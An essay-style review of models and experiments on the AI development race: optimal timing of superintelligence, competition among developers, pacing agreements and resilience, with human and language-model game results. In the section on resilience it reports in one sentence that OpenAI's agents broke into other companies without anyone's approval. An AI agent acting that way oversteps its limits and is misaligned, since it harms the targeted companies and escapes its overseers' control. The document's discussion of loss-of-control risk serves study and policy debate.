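| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

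Some of these delays are longer than the one or two years that Amodei wants. They also end at an alarming level of risk. Someone who starts at a 50% risk and waits 9.4 years while it falls by a tenth each year would launch with about a 19% chance of killing everybody.

In a more detailed version, Bostrom assumes that researchers learn fastest once they have the finished system to study. Developers then often do best by moving quickly until they have the system, then pausing for some months or a few years before deploying it. But they can pause only if no rival is about to overtake them, so Bostrom's plan may itself require some control of the race. He also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

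The model's largest limitation is that it counts only people alive today. Anyone who also cares about future generations will think extinction far worse than Bostrom's formula implies. He acknowledges this, and in the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he describes concern for existing people as one possible part of a more plausible ethical view. He agrees that caring about one's children favours a longer wait, though caring about one's parents favours a shorter one. He has also told readers that he did not mean to call a 97% risk acceptable.

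The results also depend on other assumptions. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 1% a year, for example, the best delay rises from zero to 29 years if people value a year of life 3% less for each year they have to wait for it.

The steady death rate also makes short delays look too expensive. If 1 in 40 of the world's eight billion people died each year, there would be 200 million deaths. At 170,000 a day there are about 62 million, or 0.8% of the population. A year's delay at a risk of 20% would then cost about 0.6 points instead of 2, for the same 2-point gain in safety. (The cost of each further year would rise as the people now alive grew old.)

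Bostrom expects older people to prefer an earlier launch, since they have less time to wait. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, is an exception. In *Full speed ahead* he calls the case for speeding up abhorrent in present circumstances, and he worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65.

Waiting also postpones economic growth, which is part of Barnett's case for faster AI. But a slowdown at the frontier would not take away existing models, which many companies have barely begun to use. Rao (2026) even suggests in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* that pacing would bring progress sooner, because "smooth AI is fast AI". That could be true if pacing prevented a serious accident that would have provoked a much longer and clumsier halt.

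### Preparing society first

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, think alignment researchers and advocates of pacing both pay too little attention to the society that will have to live with AI systems. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and capable models to remain widely available. But they think how fast people and organisations change will limit AI's effects more than AI's capabilities will. They say AI chief executives often ignore this, as do some of the industry's fiercest critics when they treat slowing capabilities as the main way to stay safe.

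In medicine, for example, clinical trials would still take years even if AI sped up drug discovery, so they want research on making testing faster and more efficient. Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in its developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Because of failures like this, they write, the use of AI in high-stakes settings lags decades behind its invention.

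Kapoor and colleagues regard alignment as only one of many defences, and they call resilience the most neglected. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) describes a similar goal, to reduce the harm that a given AI capability does once it has spread. Against AI hacking, this could mean repairing vulnerable software, keeping backups and practising how to run a hospital without its computers. A hospital can do these things without an agreement between the United States and China, and they help whether the attacker is a criminal, a rival state or a misaligned agent.

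Resilience still needs political support. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* recommends it over drastic restrictions on what companies may release, but acknowledges that governments have been reluctant to invest in it. Backups are much less controversial than a treaty, so if a government won't pay for them, both resilience and a treaty look less likely.

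*AI is Not Normal Technology* raises a more basic objection. It grants that Narayanan and Kapoor may be roughly right about the job market in 2035, but argues that AI might change human life more than any earlier technology. Slow institutions also restrain mainly the people who go through them. A hospital waits for a trial before it uses a new drug, but OpenAI's agents broke into other companies without anyone's approval. Resilience is most useful against harms that people can survive and learn from, and would protect people much less from a system that could outthink everyone defending against it.

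The case for putting resilience first is therefore stronger if AI systems remain some way from improving themselves without human help. Kapoor and colleagues have begun testing whether agents can do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers the agents produced. Amodei, by contrast, thinks AI's growing role in building its successors has already made progress much faster. Both could be right for now, since agents may be doing a lot of well-defined research while still failing at open-ended research.

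Kapoor and colleagues say that slowing down can provide valuable time, but they object when people make preserving the status quo a goal in itself. A year's delay would also give hospitals and software companies another year to prepare.

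## How much of the danger comes from competition

Slowing the race is worth the drawbacks only if competition causes much of the danger. If a patient developer with no rivals would build something nearly as dangerous, a slowdown would achieve little except delay. Nobody can observe the same technology being developed both with and without competition, so the evidence comes mostly from mathematical models. A few researchers have also run experiments in which paid participants act as AI companies.

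### Teams that cut corners to win

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ. It then chooses how careful to be, from s = 0 (no precautions) to s = 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

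A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, it gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 1, a team minds losing as much as it minds a disaster. The parameter µ sets how much skill matters in the race. When µ is large, skill mostly decides who wins, but when it is small, a team can overtake a more skilful rival by cutting corners.

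Armstrong and colleagues then work out the equilibrium, the level of care at which no team would gain by changing its own choice. In the simplest case, no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team lowers s slightly, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway, which are 1 in n if there are n teams. The gain and the loss balance at:

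s = µ ÷ (e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, teams choose total safety. More teams or more enmity therefore mean less care. This table applies the model's formulas, with µ = 2, to get the chance of disaster:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
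| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

In the model, teams are safest when they don't know anyone's capability, including their own, because a team that knows it is weak has more reason to gamble. If every team's capability is public, the leader is only as careful as its lead allows. For example, when teams consider a rival's victory as bad as a disaster (e = 1), a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of s = 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster.

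In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu finds instead that a race is usually safer when each side can see the other's capability than when each knows only its own, because rivals who see a large gap compete less. The exception is a race in which a small advantage almost settles who wins. This matters for any agreement that lets rivals inspect each other, because the inspectors may also learn who is ahead.

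Adding teams doesn't always increase the danger either. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters a great deal, only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team rarely beats many rivals. With e = 1 and µ = 10, the chance of disaster is 1.3% for two teams and 0.5% for five.

The model can't be used to show that competition is the source of the danger, because that is one of its assumptions. In the model, any team can choose total safety (s = 1), and a team with no rivals has no reason to choose less. MIRI would say that no developer can choose s = 1 today, however long it waits. If the safest available choice were s = 0.05, even a lone developer would face a 95% chance of disaster, and the number of teams would hardly matter.

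### How many rivals is too many

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model a more realistic choice, in which each company divides its resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a company's chance of being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Safety work lowers the chance of doom but delays AGI. When more companies share the same total resources, more of the total goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

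When there are enough companies, they race to build AGI even though each expects a net loss from building it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AGI is worth 10 to its builder if it goes well and −30 if it goes badly, and that it goes badly 30% of the time. The builder expects 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30, or −2, and would prefer that nobody built it. But if a rival will build it at the same risk, a company that stays out expects 0.3 × −30, or −9, because it shares the harm but not the gain. As Wioletta Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), companies "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

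Grace hoped that leaders who understood the danger would want to hold back. In this model they might, but only if everyone else held back too. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita thinks this competitive pressure could explain why some companies ask for rules that would bind all of them. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar pressure between the United States and China, where each side undervalues the option to wait because it fears coming second.

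The number of companies also affects whether limiting their resources helps. Giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner. Those resources can also make AGI safer, because companies spend some of them on safety, but only if there are few enough companies that AGI is still worth building. Above that cut-off, extra resources make AGI more dangerous. A regulator considering chip restrictions would therefore need to know which side of the cut-off the three leading developers were on. Dziuda suggests reducing the number of competitors and giving more support to those that remain.

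That advice looks worse in an earlier model by one of her co-authors. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, assumes that the least careful developer determines the risk for everyone. Risk is lowest with one developer and highest with two, at least when winning is worth little compared with avoiding catastrophe. Each further rival makes everyone slightly more careful, because a small relaxation of safety is less likely to decide who wins. With N developers, the temptation to relax safety is roughly proportional to (N − 1) ÷ N², which is 0.25 for two, 0.22 for three and 0.16 for five. In this model, a merger that left two developers instead of three would increase the danger.

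The most reckless developer also sets the level of care for the rest. Polborn illustrates the opposite attitude with Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project. When Compton heard that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, he first thought accepting Nazi rule would be better than running the risk. A developer who felt that way would never trade safety for victory. But if one rival would make that trade, the cautious developer gains nothing by being safer than that rival, because the risk to everyone stays the same and only the chance of winning falls.

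In all of these models, going from one developer to two increases the danger, but the effect of adding a third varies between models. This is a reason to be wary of policies that only reduce the number of competitors. Merging all the developers into one would remove the race but concentrate power.

### Racing for 18 months, or taking 69

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses a model to quantify the effects of both remedies, more safety work and a slower race. The model covers a takeoff period from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers each choose a fixed share of their computing power to devote to capability research. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers.

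A catastrophe at any one of the three developers ruins all of them. If they all survive, one wins a commercial prize. Arriving a year before a rival multiplies a developer's odds of beating that rival by 2.5, but doesn't guarantee a win.

The hazard is the monthly rate of catastrophe, given that none has occurred yet. When AI development runs at full speed, half of the hazard comes from having dangerous models around and half from training stronger ones whose properties nobody knows. Safety knowledge reduces both. A year of safety research at the usual rate cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. Delay therefore lets knowledge build up before the most dangerous models arrive, but it also means more months spent with models that are already dangerous.

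Gan asks how much one more month of delay must reduce the total hazard before a developer accepts it. Call the monthly cost of waiting for profits r, here 0.25%. If one rule slows all the developers together, nobody loses ground, and a month is worth taking if it reduces the hazard by at least r. A racing developer requires a reduction of:

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of developers, κ (0.075) is how strongly a month's lead improves the odds of winning, and π (one half) is the prize's share of everything at stake. The first term is 3 × 0.25%, or 0.75%, because a developer counts only a third of the harm its own research does to the industry. The second is 7.5%, the loss from letting rivals get ahead. They add up to about 8.3%, so a racing developer turns down a month of delay even when the benefit would be up to 33 times the loss to the industry.

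| | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

By this measure, competition accounts for 69 of the 75 percentage points. Gan's common rule sets the pace that best serves the three developers' combined interests. It leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else, which is a reason to go slower still, and what customers lose by waiting, which is a reason to go faster.

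In the model, computing power doubles every six months regardless of how developers use it. By month 69 it has grown almost 2,900-fold, so even a research share of 0.06% is more computing power than a developer had in total at the start.

Gan also separates two reasons why competitors go too fast: the contest for the prize and each developer's neglect of the harm it does to the others. Removing the contest closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule if it is done first, but only 39% if the neglect is removed first. The two strengthen each other, because a developer that ignores most of the harm it causes will take larger risks for the same prize. Averaged over both orders, the contest explains about 65% of the gap.

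One developer acting alone can reduce the danger, but not by much. If it drops to 0.06%, its rivals slow from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is about a quarter of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to every developer. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful that a company's credible promise to go slowly would persuade its rivals to slow down too. In Gan's model, the rivals' response depends on the size of the prize, and a small amount of restraint can even make them speed up.

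### More safety work, or a slower race

If every developer must instead spend 25% of its computing power on safety, five times as much as before, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 53.6%. Part of the benefit disappears because developers respond to the lower danger by racing harder, putting all their remaining computing power into capability research and leaving nothing for customers. With the same safety spending and a common rule on speed, the chance is 4.1%.

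This result favors controlling the race less decisively than it appears to, because it does not compare regulation with alignment research. Somebody would also have to enforce a safety share that binds every developer. Gan also assumes that extra computing power improves safety rather little. Under this assumption, half of what researchers learn requires no dedicated computing power, and the other half grows with the square root of the amount they get. Five times as much computing power therefore makes learning only 0.5 + 0.5 × √5, or about 1.6, times as fast.

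A breakthrough in alignment research is more like an increase in what researchers learn each month from the resources they have. Gan tries this too, and finds that doubling the productivity of safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe in a race to 44%, even though developers speed up as far as they can. The best shared rule that delays AI by no more than a year leaves the chance at 47%.

So if the longest slowdown anyone can get is one year, doubling the productivity of safety research would do slightly more good than the slowdown. A common rule with no limit on delay would do far better than either. By these figures, the doubling is worth about as much as a 45% chance of getting that rule. The model doesn't include the difficulty of inventing better methods or negotiating the rule, so it can't show which would be harder to achieve.

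### What Gan assumes

The starting numbers come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. They include the three companies, the 18 months, the 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, and a guess that regulation could reduce that chance to 40%. All of these are judgements. Gan uses the 40% figure to work out how productive safety research must be, then adjusts the strength of the contest until racing developers choose to spend 50% on capability research.

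The model reproduces an 18-month race because Gan built it to. The 69-month figure is a result, but it depends on all the model's inputs, including assumptions about how fast computing power grows and how quickly danger rises with capability. Gan calls the whole exercise illustrative.

A common rule helps less when the starting risk is lower. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the rule lowers it to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 points instead of 69. In that case, the contest for the prize accounts for an average of 44% of the gap in risk between racing and following the rule.

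If the starting risk is below about 12%, no version of the contest makes developers choose a speed of 50%. Each gains so little from slowing down that they would go faster than that even if speed didn't help them win the prize. The median AI researcher's risk estimate of 5–10% is below this threshold, so the method would fail there. But that estimate is for AI in general, while Gan's figure is for a world already racing through takeoff at full speed, where the risk should be higher.

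The fit also fails if takeoff at full speed lasts less than about 13 months. That is a realistic possibility, since the AI Futures Project's median forecasts for the length of that period run from 9 to 18 months. But developers still race as fast as they can if Gan shortens takeoff to 9 or 12 months and keeps the contest as strong as before.

If safety researchers learn nothing, an extra month of delay only leaves people exposed to dangerous models for longer. In Gan's calibration, there would then be no reason for the common rule to slow anybody down. Even at half the assumed rate of learning, the method yields no stable race in which all three developers make the same choice.

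The model's case for delay is therefore weak if Yudkowsky is right about today's alignment research. The model starts once AI can already automate machine-learning engineering, so it does not cover the open-ended halt he proposes. Gan also leaves out any danger after takeoff ends, assuming that an AI still under control could help align its successors.

### Publishing everything at once

Gan finds one way to slow the race without setting a speed limit. If every developer immediately published each discovery about making AI more capable, none of them could get ahead, so speed would no longer help anyone win the prize. Research by one developer would also move all the others forward, so each developer would have to consider the danger from all of them. In the model, they slow down to the pace of the common rule.

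This is consistent with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information makes races more dangerous. Teams in their model learn only how capable their rivals are, and they use that to decide when to gamble. Gan's developers share the capabilities themselves, so they gain nothing by gambling.

The result requires complete and immediate publication. A developer that publishes three months late keeps three months of its lead, and one that hides its best idea again has a private reason to speed up, so someone would have to prevent both delay and concealment. Today's open-weight releases are a poor approximation of such publication because the models lag behind the frontier and a company can release one without explaining all the research behind it.

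Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who could read the same publications without contributing any. The model covers only catastrophes from misaligned AI. It omits the risk that publications could help a criminal or a hostile government build something dangerous on purpose, which is a common reason for keeping such research secret.

### People in the race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave when speed is rewarded. They recruited participants online, and 340 completed the experiment. Each played a company in a two-company race and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5.

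If both players chose Safe, each earned 1 point for the round, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the Safe player 0.6. The game had a 20% chance of ending after each round from the fifth on. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split them.

Unsafe choices also built up a risk that the winner, but not the loser, would suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. For a winner who always chose Unsafe, the risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A winner who made half as many Unsafe choices faced half the risk.

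The temptation to choose Unsafe was strong. In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each. But choosing Unsafe once is enough to win the whole prize from a player who never does. Even in the 90% group, the player who does this expects about 99 points and the other gets 8.6. If both always choose Unsafe, they expect only about 7 points each in the 90% group, but about 61 each in the 10% group, slightly more than if both always choose Safe.

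Excluding the first round, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% in both the 60% and 90% groups. Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that people's general appetite for risk, which they measured with a separate gamble, would affect their choices. The results supported neither prediction.

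The clearest pattern to come out of a further search of the data was that participants tended to follow their rivals. The odds that a participant would choose Unsafe were roughly twice as high after a rival chose Unsafe as after a rival chose Safe. The participants could have been retaliating, protecting themselves or simply copying.

The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless, the finding in the paper's title, is weaker. The effect appears mainly after rounds in which both players chose Safe. It is only just statistically significant (p = 0.048) when the analysis adjusts for each person's first choice, and not significant otherwise. After rounds in which the participant chose Unsafe and the rival chose Safe, the estimate is in the opposite direction. Since this was one of several patterns the researchers looked for after their predictions failed, somebody should repeat the experiment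 before anyone relies on the finding.

The experiment also doesn't show how much recklessness competition causes, because every participant had a rival. Some people might have chosen Unsafe just as often if they had been trying to reach a target alone. A group of solo players would have been a useful comparison.

### Language models in the race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano and between 73% and 83% for the three Gemini models. Human participants chose Unsafe 56% of the time.

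Very different behaviour can produce similar averages. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. Its choices were close to the best plan for two players who can count on each other to follow it, and much more sensitive to risk than people's choices were. GPT-5.4-nano had nearly the same average as the humans, but its choices didn't depend strongly on any one factor, while the humans' choices depended mostly on what the rival had just done.

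These results don't reliably measure how much weight each model gives to safety. Telling a model to play as a bolder or more cautious executive changed its rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. Pham and colleagues also tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, on its comprehension of the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a round changed the state of play only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. They didn't run this full test on the seven models, so a reasonable-looking choice by one of those may not come from reasoning about the race.

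In races with three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model's rate rose steadily with the number of players. But adding players also changed the payoffs and made the instructions longer, so these results are little help in deciding between the race models that predict different effects from a third competitor.

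### From players to companies

Games like these can show that ordinary people will take serious risks when a rival might gain by taking them first, even if they have no special liking for risk. They can't be used to estimate how often Anthropic or OpenAI will skip a test. A company has months to decide, staff who may object and customers who may leave if its product misbehaves. Its leaders can also talk to their rivals, which the participants could not do. The prize is far larger than £2, and a catastrophe would hurt the losers of the race as much as the winner.

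That last difference could make companies more careful or less careful. A company that would suffer from its rival's disaster has more reason to want everyone to be careful. But, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues point out, it also gains less by being careful alone, since staying out of the race won't protect it.

The experiment is more useful for raising questions about companies than for answering them. If companies respond to rivals as the participants did, one developer's shortcut should make others more likely to take shortcuts, and visible restraint should sometimes spread too. Researchers could check this by comparing what companies do after a rival shortens its safety testing with what they do after a rival delays a release to finish testing.

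## Whether rivals who want to win can agree to slow down

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would favour a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei said he would also prefer that, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". The economists Fudenberg and Koh begin *Racing to Ruin* (2026) with this exchange and ask why coordination is so hard when both sides want it.

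An agreement to slow down needs much less enforcement if each side would rather keep it than break it. For selfish rivals, that depends on how bad they think a catastrophe would be compared with the benefit of winning, and on what they expect each other to do.

### When cheating stops paying

In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post from August 2026, the philosophy PhD student Vaughn Papenhausen works out when a selfish player would keep a promise not to build superintelligence. Two rivals each choose to build or to pause. If both pause, each gets 0. If one builds an aligned superintelligence first, it gets W and the other loses W. There is a probability p that the winner loses control of its AI, in which case both get D, a large negative number that stands for doom.

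Suppose the rival pauses. A player who builds anyway expects:

(1 − p) × W + p × D

Pausing gives 0, so cheating pays only while this sum is positive. It reaches zero at:

p = W ÷ (W − D)

Below that value the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Above it the game is a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to pause if it is sure that the other will. The threshold falls quickly as doom gets worse:

| How bad doom is, compared with how good winning is | Chance of doom above which cheating doesn't pay |
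|---|---|
| Equally bad | 50% |
| 9 times as bad | 10% |
| 99 times as bad | 1% |

The same formula gives the 45% threshold in Grace's game. A lone builder there gains 9 if all goes well and loses 11 if it doesn't, and 9 ÷ (9 + 11) = 45%.

Papenhausen was answering Hunter Ash, an online critic of AI safety advocates, who had argued that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". Ash's argument holds only for someone who thinks doom is no worse than winning is good. Amodei and Musk have both put the chance of doom at 10% or more. If they think doom is more than nine times as bad as winning is good, they should prefer a pause that everyone keeps to building alone.

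Ash worried mainly about losing. If a rival secretly builds an aligned superintelligence, he wrote, it is too late for the other side to retaliate by building its own. But the loser's payoff doesn't appear in the formula. Fear of losing gives a side a reason to build when its rival is building, but not to break an agreement that the rival is keeping.

A reader of the post suggested that the people in charge might value winning much more than this, because building superintelligence quickly could let them live almost forever instead of dying of old age. A larger W raises the threshold, which returns to 50% if W is as large as doom is bad. Papenhausen replied that most government decision-makers don't take life extension into account, though the heads of AI companies might. A chief executive could therefore sincerely fear doom and still find cheating worthwhile.

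### One optimist is enough

The formula gives a single answer because both players use the same estimate of p. Suppose instead that they agree doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, so that the threshold is 10%, but one thinks the chance of doom is 20% and the other thinks it is 5%. Each expects the following, in units of W:

| | Both pause | Builds alone | Pauses while the rival builds | Both build |
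|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist (20%) | 0 | −1.0 | −2.6 | −1.8 |
| Optimist (5%) | 0 | 0.5 | −1.4 | −0.45 |

The optimist does better by building, whether or not the pessimist builds. The pessimist would keep the agreement if the optimist did, but since the optimist is going to build, the pessimist does better by building too. They end up worse off than if both had paused, even by the optimist's estimate.

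Whether each player's estimate is above or below the threshold matters more than how far apart the estimates are. Players who put the chance of doom at 20% and 80% disagree widely, but both would keep the deal. Players who agree on the chance can still disagree about how bad doom is. A player who thinks doom is only four times as bad as winning is good has a threshold of 20%, and at a 15% risk would cheat on a partner whose threshold is 10%. An agreement therefore depends on the least worried party that is able to build.

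The optimist doesn't even have to exist, because suspicion can be enough. With doom nine times as bad as winning is good, a player should pause only if it believes that its rival will pause with a probability above (1 − p) ÷ 9p:

| Own estimate of the chance of doom | Confidence needed that the rival will pause |
|---|---|
| 12% | 81% |
| 15% | 63% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 50% | 11% |

A player just over the threshold must be nearly certain that the rival will pause too, while one who thinks doom is 50% likely can pause with very little trust. Fear of losing raises the confidence required. A player who thinks doom is 20% likely needs to be 44% confident in the rival, but would need only 29% if losing did them no harm.

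The pessimist can still hold the optimist to the deal by threatening to build too, provided it can see the optimist start and respond in time. The optimist values a race between both players at −0.45, which is worse than a joint pause, so it would prefer to pause if it couldn't build alone. This threat fails if the optimist doesn't much mind losing. With a loser's payoff of zero, the optimist expects a gain of 0.025 from a shared race and would choose to race. Otherwise, much depends on whether rivals can watch and respond to each other, which they can't do in a game where each moves only once.

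### Keeping pace with safety

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time and can see how capable the other is. A firm's speed ranges from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a race). A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or of society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed g, which is below 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once it goes above, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Pacing means advancing at speed g.

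The firms care only about profits. A firm's profits grow at a rate α when it races and shrink at a rate β when its rival does, so if both race, profits grow at α − β. Two cutoffs for the hazard follow:

- (1 − g) × (α − β), the extra growth that both firms get if they race together instead of pacing together;
- (1 − g) × α, the growth that one firm gives up by pacing while its rival races.

In an example with invented rates, a firm's own racing adds 60% a year to its profits, its rival's racing takes away 40%, and safety advances at half of full speed. For simplicity, the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold. The cutoffs are then 10% and 30% a year.

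If the hazard is below 10% a year, the firms race. Both do better racing together than pacing together, so either would break a promise to pace. Between 10% and 30%, racing and pacing are both stable, and each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Above 30%, pacing is stable but racing isn't, because a leader gains by slowing down even if its rival never does. The danger depends on the most capable firm, so a leader that keeps to the safety threshold removes the danger until its rival overtakes it.

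An agreement could make the most difference in the middle region. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, two firms that start level are each about 16% better off pacing together than racing. But if a firm with a small lead slows down and its rival never does, the leader ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had kept racing. The firms can sustain an agreement with a threat. Each firm paces as long as the other has always paced, and if either stops pacing, both race from then on.

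Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain because firms give up less by being careful. If safety advances at three quarters of full speed instead of half, the cutoffs in the invented example fall to 5% and 15%. The firms would then no longer race at a hazard of 20% a year, where both racing and pacing had been possible.

Alignment research could therefore make a slowdown easier to agree on, as well as making AI systems safer. In Gan's model, by contrast, developers respond to more safety work by racing harder. But advancing at any speed carries some risk in that model, whereas Fudenberg and Koh assume there is a speed at which firms can advance without risk. They also assume that safety improves at a constant rate for free. Real alignment research takes money and computing power, and nobody can observe how much capability is safe.

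Racing can remain a stable outcome even when safety progress speeds up. Suppose the hazard is zero at the threshold and grows as the firms get further ahead of safety, which seems more realistic than a sudden jump. For some levels of risk, the race is then stable even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can. Racing firms pull ahead of safety only slowly, so the danger also builds slowly, and neither firm has enough reason to stop while the other continues. Both firms could prefer to pace and still need something, such as a public commitment, to make each expect the other to pace too.

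Rivals may also wait too long to agree to slow down. If safety research is already far behind, waiting for it to catch up means a long period of exposure to dangerous models without any growth in profits. Once the gap is large enough, even firms that would have kept pace with safety research from the start prefer to keep racing. On this account, someone who doubts that alignment research is close to catching up should want an agreement sooner.

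### What secrecy and suspicion do

AI companies use new models internally before they release them, so rivals can't see each other's true capability. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay between building a model and deploying it, during which the other firm can't see it. If the delay is six months and firms developing safely move at half speed, a firm that cheats gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed work before its rival can notice. The cheating firm keeps that lead even if the rival then starts racing.

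Their formula, applied to the same invented rates, gives the longest delay at which pacing can survive:

| Hazard above the safety threshold, per year | Longest delay that pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 10% | none |
| 11% | 3 months |
| 12% | 6 months |
| 15% | 15 months |
| 20% | 35 months |
| 30% or more | any |

A few months of secrecy can undermine pacing when the danger is barely large enough to make it worthwhile, but secrecy matters much less when the danger is greater. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by embedding evaluators from METR, which tests frontier models. A company that wants its rivals to slow down therefore has a selfish reason to let outside evaluators in.

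*Racing to Ruin*, their earlier paper, models suspicion directly. In that model, stopping is permanent and the danger comes only from developing more capable technology, so the danger ends once both firms stop. Each firm thinks its rival may be a type that never stops, whatever happens, which is how an extreme optimist would behave.

Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that would each like to stop racing at once if the other did too, and find that the outcome depends on how much they trust each other. With little trust, both firms race until disaster, which is certain to happen eventually. With moderate trust, stopping immediately and racing to disaster are both stable. With high trust, two sensible firms are very unlikely to race forever.

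When rivals trust each other moderately, faster detection of whether the other has stopped can destroy an agreement. A firm that will soon find out whether its rival has stopped loses little by waiting for confirmation before it stops too, but if both firms wait, neither stops. Even faster detection restores the agreement only when it is so quick that stopping first is safe. This danger is separate from the gambling in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

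Two competitors with perfect information and perfect trust are still less careful than one firm alone. With one set of example values from *Racing to Ruin*, a firm whose rival never got started would stop after about 1.9 units of progress. Two rivals with equal progress could go as far as 3.5, where the hazard of going further is almost twice as high.

### States that pause and can still win

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a moratorium on superintelligence could be in a state's own interest. Two states each choose to race or to pause. If a state that races wins, there is a 15% chance that its superintelligence will escape control. A state that pauses avoids this risk by putting safety first, and it can still win, but at worse odds. If the states are equally capable, racing against a state that pauses raises a state's chance of winning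 from 50% to 82%. If they are less certain about what it takes to build superintelligence, its chance rises only to 68%.

The table applies the formulas in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* to two equally capable states. It gives the harm of losing control on a scale where a safe win is worth 1.

| | A joint pause is stable if losing control costs more than | Each pauses whatever the other does above |
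|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, requirements fairly certain | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, requirements less certain | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the value, requirements fairly certain | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Between the two figures in each row, the states are in a stag hunt, so each will slow down only if it trusts the other to do the same. Agreement is easier when neither state can be confident that sprinting would bring victory, and when the winner gains a smaller advantage.

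These thresholds are low. At a 15% risk, doom has to be 5.7 times as bad as winning is good before Papenhausen's players keep a deal, compared with 1.6 times in the first row here. Most of the difference arises because Papenhausen's players give up superintelligence altogether, while a state that pauses in this model still has an even chance of winning safely if its rival pauses too. This kind of pause is closer to a delay for safety work than to the open-ended halt that Yudkowsky wants.

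A gap in capability creates another problem. Suppose one state would have a 90% chance of winning if both chose the same strategy. With the values in the first row, this state pauses whenever losing control costs more than about 1, whatever its rival does, because it will probably win anyway. But the weaker state can raise its chance of winning from 10% to 33% by racing while the leader pauses, so it races unless the cost exceeds 3.7. Between these two thresholds, the leader's restraint may be sensible, but the weaker state still races, a situation Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion".

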